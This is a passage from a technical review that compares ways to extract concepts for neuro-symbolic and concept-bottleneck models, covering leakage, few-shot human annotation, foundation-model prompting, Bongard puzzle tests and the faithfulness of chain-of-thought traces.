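| People, 340 examples, extended with CLIP | 99 / 91 | 98 / 69 | 80 / 82 |

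The concept score averages the F1 for "present" and "absent", so a model that always answered "absent" would get about 45. On CelebA, the three automatic systems scored only 9 to 13 points higher, yet they predicted gender better than the model trained on human annotations.

The 2025 paper found the same gap, but its concept scores are hard to interpret. It reports an AUC of 0.31 for LaBo on Shapes3d, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while Debole and colleagues report 0.72 for the same system. The 2025 paper's lower figures look more like the area under a precision–recall curve, where guessing would score about 0.14, the share of positive cases here. Both papers rank the systems in much the same order.

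Leakage helps to explain how poor concepts can produce good labels. The 2025 paper measures it on a scale from 0 to 1, using a test that starts with the least relevant concepts. On Shapes3d, leakage was 0.81 for LaBo and 0.64 for LF-CBM, compared with 0.18 for the model trained on human annotations. Outputs named after irrelevant properties, such as the colour of the wall, therefore carried information about whether the object was a red pill.

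On CelebA, a model trained on LLaVA's annotations had a leakage of 0.99, although its concepts were more accurate than those of the other automatic systems. LLaVA's prompt may have contributed to the leakage, because it gave the person's gender before the questions about lipstick or a beard. But on CUB, leakage was at most 0.02 for the automatic systems and 0.10 for the model trained on human annotations.

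### Adding a few human annotations

The last row of the table shows the system that Debole and colleagues propose. People annotate 340 examples, which is 0.7% of the training images in Shapes3d and 7% in CUB. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from similar known cases, then predicts the concepts of every other image. It measures similarity with the pretrained model's lists of numbers:

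similarity = α² × exp(−distance² / 2ρ²)

Both α and ρ are learned. With α = ρ = 1, an annotated image has a similarity of 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.14 at distance 2, so the closest annotated images have the most influence.

This raised the concept score on Shapes3d to 91, from 57 for the best automatic system. The system's confidence also matched its accuracy much better than its competitors' did, so it could request human annotations for the concepts with the lowest confidence.

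It worked about as well with DINOv3, a model trained on images without text. On CUB, the concept score rose from 82 to 89. DINOv3 can't link a phrase like "striped breast" to an image, so the meaning of every concept had to come from the human annotations. The pretrained model provided the similarities between images, which seem to be more reliable than a pretrained model's matches between images and concept names.

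The hardest test used photographs of skin lesions, with seven types of lesion as the concepts. All three automatic systems had a concept score of 42, which is no better than always answering "absent". With 340 expert annotations, the score rose to 67. Annotation is especially expensive in medicine, but these pretrained models were of little use there without it.

Debole and colleagues published these results in May 2026, but CLIP dates from 2021. According to the 2025 paper, bottleneck models rarely use larger vision-language models because of the cost of running them. The scores are therefore evidence about a common engineering practice, but only weak evidence about how well the largest current models recognise concepts.

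### The case for prompting instead of training

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, argue that engineers should usually stop training extractors from scratch. They propose neuro-symbolic prompting instead. A foundation model, which is a large pretrained model applicable to many tasks, receives an input and a request such as "determine the digit", and an ordinary program processes its replies. The prompts include a few annotated examples, such as five digits or nine leaf shapes, so the method still uses a little concept supervision.

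They compared prompting with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train extractors through a program. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Evaluating handwritten formulas | 96.6% | 71.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Working out family relationships from a text | 40.0% | 79.0% (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) |
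| Answering CLEVR questions | 75.0% | 90.0% (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) |
| Identifying plants from leaves | 82.3% | 50.9% (GPT-4o) |

If errors are independent, GPT-4o's 86.0% on five digits means it read about 97% of single digits correctly, compared with 99.5% for the trained system. Larger models generally did better. Accuracy on sums rose from 7.5% with the smallest Qwen model to 79% with the largest, but the largest InternVL model got no formulas right, while a smaller version got 14%. Stein and colleagues conclude that training a special extractor brings diminishing returns. However, the trained system was a weak baseline on CLEVR, where the concept learner of Mao and colleagues had reached 99%, though in a different set-up.

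Their second criticism is that trained extractors fit the peculiarities of a dataset. Adding 3% random noise to the images lowered accuracy on formulas by 21 points for the trained system and 6 for the prompted one, and accuracy on leaves by 11 and 6 points respectively. In one sum, the last digit looked like a 1 but its correct value was 2. Gemini read it as a 1 and Scallop as a 2, and Stein and colleagues suspect that Scallop had memorised the image.

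The third criticism is about grounding. The program for leaves is a decision tree that uses the leaf's edge, shape and texture. When Scallop identified a plant correctly and Gemini did not, Scallop had often reported properties that people could not see. Stein and colleagues call this symbol hallucination, a term that covers both reasoning shortcuts and cases where an imperfect program gives the right answer only if it receives wrong concepts.

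Ten people judged 45 of Scallop's readings and rejected 59% of those for edges, 60% for shapes and 47% for textures. These rates are close to half, and people often disagreed with each other, especially about texture. The sample also included only leaves on which Scallop succeeded and Gemini failed, so it doesn't show how accurate either model's concepts were overall.

In a similar comparison on family relationships, none of the answers that Scallop got right and Gemini got wrong were based on the correct facts. But the rules were incomplete, so correct facts did not always lead to an answer. In one example, Gemini extracted the relationships correctly but the program could not derive an answer from them, while Scallop reached the right answer using an invented fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son. The best remedy there would be to add the missing rules.

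Another leaf shows that a concept's meaning can be unclear. Gemini called the leaf oblong, which is how it looked because it was folded, while Scallop called it elliptical, the typical shape for its species. Gemini was right if "shape" means the shape visible in the photograph. But the decision tree needs the species' typical shape, so it would identify the plant correctly only from Scallop's answer.

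Training cannot push a prompted extractor towards wrong concepts that happen to satisfy the rules, because the extractor is never corrected using the final label. This is the strongest reason to use one, though the accuracy table doesn't show it. The extractor still makes mistakes, but with fixed rules most of them produce wrong labels that an engineer can notice, as with the leaves. Bottleneck models such as LF-CBM lose this advantage because they learn their weights from the labels and can adapt to wrong concepts.

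Stein and colleagues accept that specialised fields may lack suitable pretraining data, as the results on skin lesions also suggest. They recommend fine-tuning (training a pretrained model further on the new task). They acknowledge that this could bring back the problems of training, but expect a capable starting model to limit them.

### Basic visual concepts

*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024) tested simpler concepts in images less familiar than digits and leaves, using 100 puzzles that Mikhail Bongard published in 1970. Each puzzle shows six diagrams on the left that share a property and six on the right that lack it. Solving it means stating the rule that separates the two groups, such as triangles on one side and quadrangles on the other.

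OpenAI's o1 solved 43 puzzles on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 25 each. The best of 20 human participants solved 68. When given ten possible rules to choose from, o1 found the right one in 91 puzzles, although some of that improvement may have come from eliminating implausible options.

A second test is closer to what a concept extractor does. The experimenters told the models the two concepts and asked which one applied to each diagram. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified all 12 diagrams correctly in only 30 puzzles. This is a strict standard, since a model that classified 90% of diagrams correctly, with independent errors, would get all 12 right in about 28 puzzles.

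Some of the errors were systematic, however. Claude and GPT-4o classified almost every spiral as clockwise. In another puzzle, the models had to identify which side of a shape's cavity a small circle was on, but their answers closely followed whether the circle was in the left or right half of the whole diagram. This is a wrong grounding, in which the pretrained model gives the concept a consistent but incorrect meaning. A rule about objects to the left of a cavity would receive false inputs however carefully it was written.

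Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores describe the end of 2024 and the beginning of 2025. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) repeated both tests, solving puzzles and classifying diagrams by a given rule, with newer models. It also proposes a hybrid in which programs with adjustable parameters handle the geometry and a language model handles the more abstract ideas, on the grounds that the puzzles require both broad knowledge and precision, which programs are better at.

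### Right answers through wrong concepts

Pretrained models can also give correct answers without recognising the relevant concepts. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, o1 solved 44 puzzles in at least two of three attempts. On just 14 of these, it also classified every diagram correctly and named the right rule when asked to suggest several. The stronger models in particular often stated the right rule and then misapplied it to individual diagrams.

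Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models guess a likely rule from the whole set of diagrams without checking it on each one. They also acknowledge that the puzzles may have been in the training data, in which case a model could remember a solution. If either explanation is right, a correct rule is weak evidence that the model saw the property in the diagrams. The classification test counts a single misread diagram as a failure, which accounts for part of the mismatch.

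This affects traceability much as an ordinary reasoning shortcut does, although the models did not learn the concepts from puzzle answers through fixed rules. Marconato and colleagues extend the problem of reasoning shortcuts to foundation and language models, among other areas. CLIP's nearly perfect labels and poor concepts on the Kandinsky patterns in rsbench may be one example. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* also cites earlier work on shortcut learning in language models and warns that automatic annotation can pass such defects on to a smaller extractor.

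Pretraining therefore removes one cause of wrong concepts, the pressure to fit labels through a particular set of rules, but other causes remain. For example, a pretrained model may associate a word with something that often appears near the thing the word names. Engineers still have to compare the model's concepts with human annotations from the setting where they plan to use it.

### Program traces and written reasoning

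A language model can also solve a problem without a separate program, by writing out its reasoning step by step. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, can look much like the trace of a neuro-symbolic predictor.

Suppose a text says that Ben is Anna's brother and Carl is Ben's son, and the question is how Carl is related to Anna. In a neuro-symbolic system, the language model extracts the two facts, and a program applies the rule that a brother's son is a nephew. The answer necessarily follows from the recorded facts and the rule. If the model wrongly recorded Ben as Anna's father, the program would answer "brother", and a reader could find the mistake by checking the record against the text.

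A model that writes its own reasoning might state the same two facts and conclude "nephew" without deriving the answer from them. It could also state both facts correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. Stein and colleagues point out that a chain of thought is not guaranteed to describe what determined the answer. Similarly, a model can write down a traffic rule and then choose an action that breaks it, while a rule layer would exclude that action.

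The Bongard experiments provide some indirect evidence. The models were prompted to analyse the diagrams step by step, yet they often gave correct rules for diagrams that they could not classify by those rules. If they had derived each rule by examining every diagram, they should have classified the diagrams correctly. But the two tests used separate prompts, so the results don't show how a model computed any given answer.

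A more direct test would change one written step and let the model continue. If the changed step said that Ben was Anna's father and the model still answered "nephew", that step probably did not determine the answer. An engineer would have to repeat this test for each step and each problem, whereas a program's rules show how a changed fact affects the answer.

Stein and colleagues also found that programs improved accuracy. On increasingly complex questions about family relationships and CLEVR scenes, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy stayed high and fairly stable with a program, and was lower with chain of thought alone. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but their written reasoning still carries no guarantee.

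Neither kind of explanation guarantees that the concepts are true. Someone also has to write the program, and Stein and colleagues consider choosing the concepts and the program automatically the main unsolved problem. In their examples, ChatGPT wrote correct code for a simple statistical calculation but incorrect code for a CLEVR question. LEFT similarly lost most of its points on puzzles because of GPT-3.5's translations. When a language model supplies the concepts and writes the program, anyone who wants to rely on the trace has to check both.
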